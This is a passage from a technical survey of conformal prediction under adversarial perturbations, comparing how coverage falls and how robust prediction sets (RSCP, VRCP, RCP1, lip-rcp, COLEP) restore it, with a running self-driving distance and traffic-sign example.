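| All members attacked, close agreement | 22.0 | 0.51 | 13.7 | 21.1 to 22.9 | no |
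| All members attacked, loose agreement | 22.0 | 1.48 | 4.7 | 19.3 to 24.7 | no |

The interval contains the true distance d if |μ(x + δ) − d| ≤ q · σ(x + δ), or equivalently if

σ(x + δ) ≥ |μ(x + δ) − d| / q

With q = 1.8, the interval covers the true value only if the spread σ is at least 0.56 m for every metre of error. The clean spread of 0.53 m is enough for errors up to 0.95 m, but an error of 7 m requires a σ of 3.9 m. Covering the average FGSM shift of 18.34 m that Chen and colleagues measured for nearby cars would require a σ of about 10 m.

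A conservative planner might use the near end of the interval instead of the mean to decide when to brake. If the attack affects one ensemble member, the near end is 11.7 m. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the time to collision is 2.9 s, well below the 5.0 s braking threshold, so the car brakes. If all the members are wrong and agree closely, the near end is 21.1 m and the time to collision is 5.3 s, so the car still does not brake.

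Whether σ grows fast enough depends on how many members the attack affects. If it shifts k of the m estimates equally, the earlier formulas give a ratio of error to disagreement of √(k/(m − k)). The interval contains the true value, however large the shift, as long as this ratio is at most 1.8, which holds when at least 24% of the members remain correct.

In the earlier case of a five-member ensemble with four members attacked, the alarm did not sound for shifts of up to 3.5 m. The interval excludes the car once the shift exceeds 2.6 m, so for shifts between 2.6 m and 3.5 m the interval is wrong and no alarm sounds.

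### Measured loss of coverage

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured this loss of coverage on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They calibrated a standard classifier on clean images for 90% coverage. Coverage was 90% on clean test images but fell to about 30% on images with an adversarial perturbation of limited L2 norm, so the prediction set omitted the true label in roughly seven cases out of ten.

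Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, also found that the standard method missed its coverage target on adversarial images, in their case with 100 classes. They distinguish coverage for every perturbation within the budget from coverage averaged over random perturbations. The first implies the second, but not the other way round. A test with random noise can therefore show that a conformal method tolerates a noisy camera, but not how it would perform against an attacker.

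In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. They used PGD with 100 steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255 against standard classifiers. Unlike in the results above, coverage stayed close to its target, because the two groups of images remained exchangeable. But the prediction sets became almost useless because they contained nearly all of the 10 or 100 classes, compared with an average of 1.03 or 2.39 labels on clean images.

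The sets are large because the attack damages the classifier so badly. Once the attack has pushed the true label's probability close to zero, a threshold calibrated on attacked images to admit the true label 90% of the time must also admit most other labels, since their probabilities are close to zero too. Calibrating on clean images doesn't fix the problem, because the sets then leave out true labels.

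Adversarial training helped considerably. Liu and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at the same budget. The average set contained 2.54 labels when there were 10 to choose from and 14.29 when there were 100, with coverage of 93% and 92%. The networks' top guesses were correct only 48% and 25% of the time, so the sets gave useful information that a single label did not.

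A network can become more accurate under attack and still produce larger prediction sets. MART, a refinement of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points on all four datasets tested, but it also enlarged the sets on each. On photographs of 200 bird species, the average set grew from 17.75 labels to 25.01. Liu and colleagues attribute this to less concentrated probabilities. They say the same of TRADES, another refinement, but in their results its sets were larger only on the birds and slightly smaller on the other three datasets. Their remedy penalizes high entropy in the training loss and weights each image according to how highly the network ranks its true label. They report that this produces smaller sets on all four datasets.

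### Attacks that enlarge the set

An attacker can also try to make the prediction set too large to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack for this purpose, called OPSA. Counting the labels in the set would require the threshold, which depends on the defender's calibration data and choice of α. OPSA instead uses the true label's own score as a reference and maximises

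M = Σₖ sigmoid( (fₖ(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)) / T )

where fₖ is the network's raw score for class k, y is the true label, and T is a small positive number. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so M is approximately the number of labels that the network ranks above the true one. Because M is smooth, the attacker can increase it with repeated, projected gradient steps, as in PGD. In tests on three sets of photographs, Bao and colleagues report larger prediction sets than existing attacks produced.

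The objective does not separate a large set from a wrong one. Suppose that a system includes every label with a raw score of at least 2 and that an attacker can produce either of two outcomes for a stop sign:

| Outcome | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5 | 1 | 0 | stop |
| A | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | all three labels |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | yield, speed limit |

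M is higher for outcome B because the wrong labels lead by a wider margin, even though B's set is smaller and no longer contains the true label. If the threshold was calibrated on clean images, OPSA may therefore reduce coverage instead of enlarging the sets. If the defender recalibrates on attacked images, the threshold has to fall far enough to include true labels with low ranks, and the sets grow.

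The interval for a distance is 2qσ wide, so the attacker widens it by raising σ. The earlier attack that spread the three estimates to 13.1, 15.0 and 16.9 m gives an interval from 12.1 to 17.9 m, about three times as wide as on the clean image. Coverage figures cannot reveal such an attack, because a wider interval around the same estimate is more likely to contain the true distance.

The practical effect again depends on the planner. Suppose the lead car is 25 m away and the gap closes at 4 m/s. The time to collision is 6.3 s, so there is no reason to warn or brake. If an attack raises σ to 3 m without changing the mean, the near end of the interval moves to 19.6 m, which corresponds to 4.9 s. A car that uses the near end to decide when to brake would then brake unnecessarily.

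### Calibrating on attacked images

Liu and colleagues preserved coverage by attacking every calibration image before computing the scores and setting the threshold as usual. If the attacker applies the same procedure to the test image, the rank argument holds again because every image has gone through the same process. The procedure may use the network's weights, but it must treat each image separately and in the same way. Li proves the coverage guarantee for perturbations that the engineers and the attacker both draw at random from a known distribution.

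In the running example, suppose that attacking the calibration images raises the threshold from 1.8 to 14. Under the attack on all members, the interval becomes 14.9 to 29.1 m, which barely contains the car. The interval is also wide on a clean image, from 7.6 to 22.4 m, because the system cannot distinguish clean images from attacked ones and applies the larger threshold to all of them.

If the attacker uses a different procedure, coverage can fall below its target by at most the total variation distance between the two score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of scores. The bound is hard to use because nobody knows the attacker's distribution in advance. Li tested network traffic classifiers against an attacker who could repeatedly query the true label's score, and coverage fell by up to 19 percentage points despite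 calibration on random perturbations.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, examine what happens when only the strength of the attack differs. Let G be the typical rate at which the true label's probability falls as the perturbation grows, and let g be the density of these probabilities near the threshold. An attack of strength ε_test lowers the probability by about G · ε_test, while calibration at strength ε_cal relaxes the threshold by about G · ε_cal. For small perturbations, this gives

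coverage ≈ 1 − α − g · G · (ε_test − ε_cal)

Their published formula doubles the effect of a mismatch, but expanding their starting expression gives the version above. Under both formulas, coverage is too low against an attack stronger than the one used for calibration and too high against a weaker one. The range of attack strengths for which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance has a fixed width, and raising ε_cal only moves the range upwards.

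Their experiments used FGSM throughout, with a target of 90%. The table gives results for CIFAR10 with a vision transformer and calibration at 8/255.

| Attack strength in training | Coverage, test at 2/255 | Coverage, test at 8/255 | Coverage, test at 14/255 | Mean set size, test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
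| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The first two rows match the theory. Without adversarial training, coverage stays between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 shifts this range of attacks to 13/255 to 18/255, which is nearly the same width. The loss of coverage is modest, but the prediction sets contain about eight of the ten classes, so coverage has little room to fall.

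The last two rows contradict the theory. Their prediction sets are very small. Coverage is close to 90% when the calibration and test attacks are equally strong, but it falls to about 70% when the test attack is only a quarter as strong. An engineer who calibrates for a strong attack therefore can't assume that weaker ones are covered.

A likely reason is that these networks were trained only on one-step attacks. A network can learn to recognise the pattern that a large FGSM step leaves in an image, and so classify such images well, without becoming resistant to other attacks. The set size of 1.11 is therefore not evidence of robustness. Liu and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained network under AutoAttack at the same budget of 8/255, and its set size was 2.54. A real attacker would have no reason to stop at one step, but Qian and Xing did not test whether coverage holds under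 a stronger method with the same budget, such as PGD.

A defender who does not know which attack to expect can calibrate for several. In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) calibrate separately on each attack in a list, including FGSM, PGD and a method that needs only the network's outputs, and then use the largest threshold. That threshold is at least as large as the one calibrated for each attack on the list, so coverage is at least 1 − α whichever of them the attacker uses.

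This reasoning assumes that the attacker uses the same method on every image. Suppose one attack pushes the true answer out of the set on 10% of images and a second does so on a different 10%. Coverage is 90% under either attack alone, but an attacker who picks the more harmful one for each image reduces it to 80%. The defender can prevent this by giving each calibration image the highest score it reaches under any attack on the list. Neither version guarantees coverage under attacks not on the list.

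Another option is to compute the score only from data the attacker cannot change. Li proves that coverage is then identical with and without an attack. In the tests on network traffic, this lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points. An attack on a car's camera does not change the radar readings, so an interval based only on radar would keep its coverage, but it would lose all the information from the camera. If the attacker can change any pixel, no part of the image can be used for a similar score.

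### How far coverage can fall

An engineer who keeps the standard method for its small sets may want to know how low coverage could fall under attack. Massena and colleagues answer this without assuming a particular attack method. For each image, they take the highest score that the true answer could reach under any perturbation within the budget ε. If that score is at or below q, no attack within the budget can remove the true answer from the set. The proportion of such images is therefore a lower limit on coverage under attack. Using the lowest possible score instead gives an upper limit.

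In the running example, suppose that perturbations within the budget can shift the mean by at most 0.3 m and reduce σ by at most 0.05 m. An image with a clean error of 0.4 m and a σ of 0.5 m has a worst possible score of 0.7/0.45, or about 1.6, so the interval still contains the truth under any attack within the budget. With a clean error of 0.6 m and the same σ, the clean score is 1.2 and the interval contains the truth, but the worst possible score is 2.0, so an attack might leave the truth outside the interval.

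To estimate the limits, the engineer counts these images in a third set of m labelled examples, separate from the training and calibration sets. A statistical correction allows for chance in the choice of examples. The corrected limits hold for all budgets at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the engineer chooses. Because the proportion of safe images can only fall as ε grows, the proof only has to check the budgets at which the true proportion crosses a multiple of 1/m. Between those budgets, the proportion changes by at most 1/m. The detailed proof adds this 1/m to the bound, while the main theorem leaves it out. With 5,000 examples, 1/m is 0.02 percentage points.

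Finding the exact worst score for a neural network is usually impractical, so Massena and colleagues use networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means that a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε changes each raw class score by at most ε. They pass the raw score through a sigmoid to get a nonconformity score between 0 and 1. This score changes by at most ε/(4T), where T controls how steep the sigmoid is.

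For example, if T = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and the threshold is 0.60, the score can rise by at most 0.05, so every example with a clean score of 0.55 or less is safe. If 4,300 of the 5,000 examples score this low, the observed proportion is 86%. With δ = 0.0001, the correction lowers the guaranteed coverage to about 83%. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network and the threshold, because the calculation already allows for the worst perturbation of each image.

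On CIFAR10, these bounds were less pessimistic than those from CROWN, a program that works through a network layer by layer to compute limits on its output. Each method used a network suited to it, so the networks may account for some of the difference. Massena and colleagues also obtained bounds on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where they could not run CROWN.

The method covers only L2 perturbations, and it needs a tight Lipschitz constant, which ordinary driving networks do not have. The guarantee also weakens as the perturbation budget grows. In the example with T = 0.5, the limit on the change in score reaches 1, the entire range, at an L2 norm of 2. Changing every colour value by 2/255 is imperceptible but has an L2 norm of about 3.04, so the guaranteed coverage would be zero.

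Gendler and colleagues had earlier proposed a lower bound that needed no third set of examples. They took M as the most an attack can raise any score, subtracted it from the threshold, and found the proportion of calibration scores still below the result. They presented this proportion as the lowest coverage the standard method could have under attack. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The theorem's coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets, so it is a fixed number, but the supposed lower bound changes with the calibration set. The proof applies a lemma that is valid only for a level chosen in advance, but the level it uses comes from the same scores as the threshold.

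If the true worst-case coverage were 70%, one calibration set might give a bound of 69% and another 71%, and the second would be false. With thousands of calibration images the error is probably small, but a bound that is sometimes too high is not a guarantee. Massena and colleagues found the same mistake in a 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues. The mistake does not affect the fall in coverage to 30%, which was measured directly on attacked test images. Auditing on separate examples avoids the problem, because the threshold is already fixed when the engineer starts counting.

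## Prediction sets that keep coverage within a stated perturbation budget

Robust prediction sets restore coverage lost under attack by including more answers, whereas an audit only estimates how far coverage could fall. If an attacker changes an image by at most ε, the robust set for the changed image contains every answer in the standard set for the original. It therefore misses the true answer no more often than the standard set does without an attack. However, larger sets give a planner less information, and some take seconds to compute.

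### Why the truth stays in the set

The system receives an attacked image x′ and does not know the clean image x, only that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For each candidate answer y, it replaces the nonconformity score s with a lower bound over the whole budget:

s_low(x′, y) ≤ the smallest s(z, y) among all images z with ‖z − x′‖ ≤ ε

It then reports every answer whose lower bound is at most q, the usual threshold from clean calibration images. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof that this works:

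1. Suppose an answer y is in the standard set for the clean image, so s(x, y) ≤ q.
2. The clean image is within ε of the attacked one, so it is one of the images z in the search. Therefore s_low(x′, y) ≤ s(x, y).
3. It follows that s_low(x′, y) ≤ q, so y is in the robust set for the attacked image.

The standard set for the clean image contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, so the robust set does too. The proof holds however the attacker found the perturbation, even if the attacker knows the network and the threshold.

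An engineer can also account for perturbations during calibration, by replacing the true answer's score on each calibration image with an upper bound over all perturbations within ε and then setting the threshold as usual. At test time, the attacked image gets its ordinary score, which cannot exceed the highest score within ε of the clean image. This highest score is exchangeable with the corresponding highest scores for the calibration images, so the rank argument again gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Unlike calibration on images attacked with PGD, this method guarantees that coverage for every attack within the budget.

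Step 2 of the proof requires the search around x′ to include x. A norm budget always satisfies this, but some physical attacks work in only one direction. A shadow can only darken a sign, so the system would have to search brighter versions of the attacked image. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) defines this reversed search for general kinds of perturbation.

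For a distance estimate with mean μ and spread σ, suppose that perturbations within the budget can shift the mean by at most Δ and change the spread by at most κ. The robust interval is then

μ ± ( Δ + q(σ + κ) )

In the attack that made all the ensemble members agree closely, the mean was 22.0 m, σ was 0.51 m and the standard interval excluded the car at 15 m. With q = 1.8, Δ = 7 m and κ = 0.02 m, the robust interval is 14.0 to 30.0 m, which contains the car. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the near end of the interval gives a time to collision of 3.5 s, so a planner that uses that distance would brake.

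The interval is just as wide on a clean image. For a car 25 m away, the near end is about 17 m, or 4.3 s, so the planner would brake unnecessarily.

### Averaging the score over random noise

The hard part is finding a lower bound that is valid but not far too low. Gendler and colleagues proposed randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which adds Gaussian noise v to the image and averages the scores:

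s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( average of s(x + v, y) over the noise v )

In the smoothing methods, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, not the spread of an ensemble. The original score must lie between 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and converts the average to a number of standard deviations.

*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* states that a perturbation of L2 norm ε changes the smoothed score by at most ε/σ. Noisy copies of the clean and attacked images form two distributions whose centres are ε/σ standard deviations apart. If the distributions overlap heavily, the average score cannot differ much between them, whatever the network's structure. The system can therefore use s̃ − ε/σ as the lower bound.

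For example, suppose a label's average score is 0.60 and σ is twice ε. Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.25, subtracting 0.50 gives −0.25, and converting back gives a lower bound of 0.40 on the average score. If σ is four times ε, the bound rises to 0.50. More noise gives a tighter bound but makes the image harder for the network to read.

The exact average would require infinitely many noisy copies. RSCP estimates it from a limited number and treats the estimate as exact, so its formal guarantee is not valid. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrects this in a version called RSCP+. As Jeary and colleagues describe it, RSCP+ allows a small probability β of estimation error, takes the 1 − α + 2β quantile of the calibration scores, and adds

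√( −ln β / 2n )

where n is the number of noisy copies. It also lowers the test scores by a statistical margin. With β = 0.001 and 1,024 copies, the addition to the threshold is 0.058. If the threshold was already above 0.942, it now exceeds 1, the highest possible average score, and the set contains every label. Halving the addition takes four times as many copies.

Two later methods make better use of the noisy copies. CAS, from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), uses the distribution of the scores across the copies instead of only their average. This leaves fewer ways for the scores to change under attack, so the bound is tighter. (The mistake that Massena and colleagues found in this paper does not affect its robust sets.)

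BinCP, from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), replaces the average score across noisy copies with a quantile, the score that a fixed share of the copies reach. It then has to bound only the probability that a noisy copy passes the threshold. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, earlier smoothing methods need about 10,000 copies for acceptably small sets, while BinCP matches CAS with about 200.

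### One noisy copy per image

RCP1, a method by Zargarbashi and colleagues, reduces the number of noisy copies of each image to one. It adds independent noise once to each calibration image and to the test image. The noisy images are still exchangeable, so the standard coverage guarantee holds on average over the noise.

RCP1 then bounds the coverage directly instead of the scores. For one test image, let b be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the truth. An attack of L2 norm ε can lower b to no less than

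Φ( Φ⁻¹(b) − ε/σ )

This function is convex in b, so its average over many images is at least its value at the average b. Coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ε/σ). To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, the engineer calibrates for a higher clean coverage, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + ε/σ).

| ε/σ | Guaranteed under attack if calibrated for 90% | Clean coverage needed to guarantee 90% | Fewest calibration images |
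|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 61% | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 24% | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

The last column follows from the standard limit α ≥ 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of calibration images.

The argument depends only on whether the set contains the true value, so it also applies to distance intervals. With 99 calibration images and ε/σ = 0.5, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 97th. If the 90th score is 1.8 and the 97th is 2.6, the interval becomes 44% wider for the same ensemble spread.

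RCP1's guarantee is weaker in one respect. With the other methods, an attack within the budget cannot remove the true answer from the set if the standard set contained it on the clean image. RCP1 ensures only that the set contains the true answer at the required rate on average over the noise. An attacker who can predict the noise can break the coverage, so a car would have to draw fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict. RCP1's sets also vary more, so the same image can produce a small set with one noise draw and a large set with another.

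In return, RCP1 is fast because it uses only one copy of each image. On ImageNet, its prediction sets were about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. The more accurate of the two systems tested used a diffusion model to remove noise from the image and then a transformer to classify it. On an H100, a data-centre processor, this took 33 ms per image with one copy and 4.3 s with 128. OpenPilot's lane model has 50 ms to process each frame, so the single-copy version would just fit if a car had comparable hardware.

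### Bounds from network verification

Jeary and colleagues get the score bounds from verification programs such as CROWN, which don't require random sampling. Their method, verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), has two versions. VRCP-I bounds the network's output for each test image, while VRCP-C does so only for the calibration images.

Suppose the program proves that the probability of "stop" stays between 0.35 and 0.80 for all perturbations within the budget. The score is one minus the probability, so it stays between 0.20 and 0.65. VRCP-I uses the lower bound, 0.20, for a test image, and VRCP-C uses the upper bound, 0.65, for a calibration image of a stop sign.

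VRCP also works for continuous quantities such as distance. In Jeary and colleagues' version, the network estimates a low and a high quantile of the quantity, and calibration widens the interval by q at each end. Suppose the two estimates for a car's distance are 14.2 and 15.8 m and q is 0.3 m. The standard interval is then 13.9 to 16.1 m. If verification shows that, within the perturbation budget, the lower estimate could be as low as 13.1 m and the upper as high as 17.0 m, the VRCP-I interval is 12.8 to 17.3 m.

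The approach supports L∞ budgets as well as L2, but it scales poorly to larger networks, which is its main limitation. On small photographs, calculating the limits took about 0.5 s per image for a network with 10 classes and 7.2 s for a larger one with 100. VRCP-I would need that time for every frame, while VRCP-C needs it only once per calibration image (about nine hours for 4,500 images at 7.2 s each) and then runs at normal speed. But VRCP-I gave slightly smaller sets on photographs and lets the engineer change ε without recalibrating.

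For large networks, exact verification takes too long, and faster methods give bounds too loose to be useful. When Massena and colleagues tried CROWN on a network with 10.7 million parameters, it ran out of memory.

### Networks whose output cannot change quickly

Massena and colleagues' own method, lip-rcp, uses the 1-Lipschitz networks from their audit. The lower bound is the ordinary score minus the largest change the budget allows. This amount is the same for every image and label, so the engineer can add it to the threshold once. In the audit example, a budget of 0.1 could change the score by up to 0.05, so a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.65. The calculation adds almost nothing to the running time.

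The sigmoid in the score is steep only in the middle, so assuming its steepest slope everywhere gives a looser bound than necessary. The system can get a tighter bound by shifting the raw output by ε and recomputing the score.

In Massena and colleagues' tests, the 1-Lipschitz constraint increased training time by 10% to 20%. It can also reduce accuracy. One of their constrained networks classified 72.6% of CIFAR10 images correctly, compared with 97.9% for the unconstrained transformer that Zargarbashi and colleagues used.

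The same limit on scores protects against an attacker who alters the calibration images. In a test with 4,750 calibration images, protecting against L2 changes of up to 0.25 to any 50 of them increased the average prediction set only from 2.07 to 2.19 labels.

### Set size, coverage and cost

The table compares methods on CIFAR10 with a target coverage of 90% and an L2 budget of 0.03. The first five rows come from Jeary and colleagues, who measured coverage under PGD, and the last two come from Massena and colleagues. The smoothing methods used 1,024 noisy copies.

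| Method | Network | Mean labels, out of 10 | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 1.72 | 87.8% |
| RSCP+ | ordinary | 10.00 | 100% |
| RSCP+ with adjusted scores | ordinary | 8.36 | 98.3% |
| VRCP-I | ordinary | 4.45 | 98.6% |
| VRCP-C | ordinary | 5.02 | 99.5% |
| CAS | 1-Lipschitz | 2.30 | 94.6% |
| lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz | 1.89 | 92.8% |

Under attack, the standard method's coverage fell only about two percentage points short of the target. To guarantee the target, VRCP needed sets two and a half to three times as large, and its coverage rose well above 90%, because the verified bounds must allow for perturbations that PGD did not find and that may not exist. Results were similar on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes (200). Under attack with an L2 budget of 0.02, standard coverage was 88.6%. VRCP-I increased the average set size from 38 labels to 72, and RSCP+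 returned all 200 labels.

The adjusted version of RSCP+ transforms the scores using another set of held-out images. Its results depended heavily on which images were in that set, and in many runs it still returned every label.

Massena and colleagues ran both CAS and lip-rcp on the same network, so these two methods can be compared more directly. Lip-rcp gave somewhat smaller sets and took 10 seconds per run, compared with 2,615 for CAS. The two groups of rows report results from different networks, so part of the gap between VRCP and lip-rcp comes from the network, not the method.

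The difference was much larger on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.02. CAS returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took 7.92 s per image, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 111 m. Lip-rcp returned 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage, in 12 ms. However, CAS ran on a network trained without noise and used only 1,024 copies, about a tenth of what smoothing methods of this kind usually need. Its failure under those conditions does not show that smoothing cannot work on large images. Even 111 labels would be too many to help a planner much, although a real driving system has far fewer classes to separate.

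Zargarbashi and colleagues later reported smaller sets for RCP1 than for VRCP or lip-rcp at similar small budgets on CIFAR10. Their highly accurate transformer probably explains some of the advantage, but being able to use such a network is a benefit of smoothing, since the other two methods could not easily do so.

### Covering most perturbations instead of all

Probabilistically robust conformal prediction (PRCP), by Ghosh and colleagues, avoids very large sets by weakening the guarantee. Massena and colleagues describe its threshold as a "quantile of quantiles". For each calibration image, the method scores the true answer under many random perturbations and takes a high quantile of those scores, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the maximum. It then takes the usual conformal quantile of these values across the images.

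The result covers most perturbations from a chosen random distribution, but an attacker can search for one of the few it leaves out. In the linear example, a 95th percentile would allow for a shift of 2 or 3 cm in the distance estimate. Even a 99.9th percentile would not cover the attack, which shifted the estimate by 5.9 m.

### Using rules about traffic signs

A stop sign is octagonal, so a "stop" label on a sign with another shape is suspicious. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses such rules to make robust prediction sets smaller. It supplements the main classifier with small networks trained to recognise shapes, border colours and symbols. A reasoning step then multiplies the weight of every combination of labels that satisfies a rule by e^w, where w is the strength of the rule.

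Suppose an attack makes the main classifier read a speed-limit sign as "stop" with probability 0.9, but the shape network correctly finds no octagon. The corrected probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · e^w)

With w = 1.5, the value used in the experiments, this is 0.67. The rule weakens the wrong label but does not overturn it, and it helps only if the attack does not also fool the shape network. COLEP's guarantee accounts for the possibility that it does by bounding the outputs of all the networks with randomised smoothing and carrying those bounds through the rules.

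The COLEP paper tested the method on 12 types of German traffic sign, using 32 × 32 pixel images and an L2 perturbation budget of 0.25. It compared COLEP with RSCP, including the correction for sampling error.

| Target coverage | RSCP: coverage, mean labels | COLEP: coverage, mean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90.3%, 1.63 | 90.5%, 1.34 |
| 90% | 96.8%, 2.36 | 97.0%, 2.13 |
| 95% | 98.3%, 2.96 | 98.6%, 2.53 |

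These results are for PGD, and the attack on COLEP targeted the small networks as well as the main one. Kang and colleagues report the same four numbers for AutoAttack at the 90% target. Two different attacks would rarely produce identical results, so the AutoAttack numbers may not be independent evidence. COLEP's advantage was larger on the other two datasets, which show animals and everyday objects. On CIFAR10, its sets averaged 2.55 labels, compared with 3.56 for RSCP.

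RSCP did far better in Kang and colleagues' tests than in Jeary and colleagues', where the corrected version returned all ten CIFAR10 labels at a budget about eight times smaller. Kang and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images and used 100,000 noisy copies of each image for certification. These two changes probably explain the difference, so training and sampling may matter at least as much as the choice of smoothing method. The reasoning step adds only 0.3 ms to each pass through the network, but running 100,000 passes per image would be impossible on the road.

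Kang and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on the coverage of standard sets under attack. In its main form, the limit depends on the same calibration scores as the threshold, so Massena and colleagues' objection to Gendler and colleagues' bound probably applies to it too. The results in the table do not use this limit.

### How the budgets compare with attacks on the road

How much an L2 budget lets an image change depends on the image size and the scale of the colour values. The following comparison assumes values from 0 to 1. Jeary and colleagues' attack uses steps of 1/255, which suggests that they use this scale. Some networks instead divide each colour by its standard deviation, which is often a little under 0.25. On that scale, the same budget would allow a change only about a quarter as large.

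A budget of 0.02 is extremely small for a 224 × 224 colour image. Changing k colour values by one 8-bit step gives an L2 norm of √k/255, so the budget allows such a change to at most 26 of the 150,528 values. The table shows what larger budgets allow and how they would affect the linear distance estimate if all its weights have the same magnitude. The standard interval for the car at 15 m is 14.0 to 16.0 m, and the spread is assumed not to change.

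| L2 budget | Example of a change that uses it up | Largest shift in the estimate | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 26 colour values by one step | 0.04 m | 14.0 to 16.0 m |
| 0.25 | about 4,060 colour values by one step | 0.49 m | 13.6 to 16.4 m |
| 3.04 | every colour value by two steps (FGSM at 2/255) | 5.9 m | 8.1 to 21.9 m |
| 17.3 | a 20 × 20 patch by half the full range | 33.6 m | 0 to 49.6 m |

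The FGSM perturbation is imperceptible, but its L2 norm is about 150 times larger than the ImageNet budget. The patch covers less than 1% of the image, but its L2 norm is more than 860 times larger than that budget.

The same visible change has an L2 norm seven times larger on a 224 × 224 image than on a 32 × 32 one, so the 0.25 budget in the traffic-sign tests is less restrictive than it looks. It allows every colour value to change by slightly more than one step. But a 4 × 4 pixel sticker that changes the values by half the full range has a norm of about 3.5, or 14 times the budget. The tests also start with an image of the sign alone, so they do not cover an attack that stops the detector from finding the sign.

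Engineers cannot just raise the budget to match these attacks. With RCP1 and σ = 0.5, a budget of 3.04 gives ε/σ ≈ 6.1, and guaranteeing 90% coverage would then require more than ten trillion calibration images. Keeping ε/σ at 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6, six times the range from black to full brightness. With the settings from the audit example, lip-rcp's simple bound already admits every label at a budget of 2.

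VRCP can use an L∞ budget, which describes FGSM and PGD more naturally. Jeary and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of one 8-bit step and about an eighth of the size of an attack at 2/255. Coverage with standard conformal prediction fell to 87.2%. VRCP-I raised it to 94.7% but increased the average prediction set from 1.74 to 2.26 labels.

### Patches, distances and road users

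Intervals built for an L2 budget are especially conservative against patches. In the linear example, the 20 × 20 patch changes 1,200 colour values by 0.5 each, so it can shift the estimate by at most 1,200 × 0.5 × 0.005, or 3 m. The L2 budget that covers this patch, 17.3, also permits changes spread over the whole image, which can shift the estimate by up to 33.6 m. A method designed for attacks confined to a small area would need a much narrower interval.

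The proof at the start of this section allows for a method that handles patch attacks. If an attacker can change only the pixels under a patch, a search over all possible contents of that patch includes the clean image. If the patch's location is unknown, the search must also cover every possible position. Computing a useful bound is difficult because hundreds of pixel values can each vary across their full range. The experiments described here all used norm budgets, so their results do not show how well conformal sets would perform against stickers or posters.

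For continuous quantities, Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP on three simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane. The network predicted an interval for the total reward over five steps from the agents' starting state. In the task where FGSM did the most damage, an L∞ budget of 0.04 reduced the coverage of standard conformal prediction from its 90% target to 74.5%. VRCP-C raised it to 96.6% with intervals 64% wider, and VRCP-I to 98.5% with intervals 74% wider. The method therefore works for intervals, but a network that estimates distance from camera images could need much wider ones, because verifying a network is far harder when its input is an image than when it is a short list of positions.

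The test closest to driving comes from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Their system produces a mask of every pixel that might belong to a chosen class, such as pedestrians. It controls the average share of the class's pixels that the mask misses, rather than coverage. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.06 and noise of σ = 0.25 (ε/σ = 0.24), calibrating for a limit of about 10% on clean images guarantees that this average stays at or below 15% under attack.

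Pedestrians filled only 1.6% of the image, but the robust mask for them covered 25% on average, compared with 19% for the standard mask. Cars filled about 5% of the image, and their robust mask covered 11%. A planner could perhaps use the car mask, but avoiding a quarter of the scene because it might contain a pedestrian would make driving difficult.

The robust masks missed 11% of pedestrian pixels and 8% of car pixels on average. For pedestrians, the standard deviation across images was 26 percentage points, so the masks missed a small share of pedestrian pixels in most images but a large share in some. A system could miss every pedestrian in 15% of images and still satisfy the guarantee.

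## Coverage over a sequence of adversarial frames

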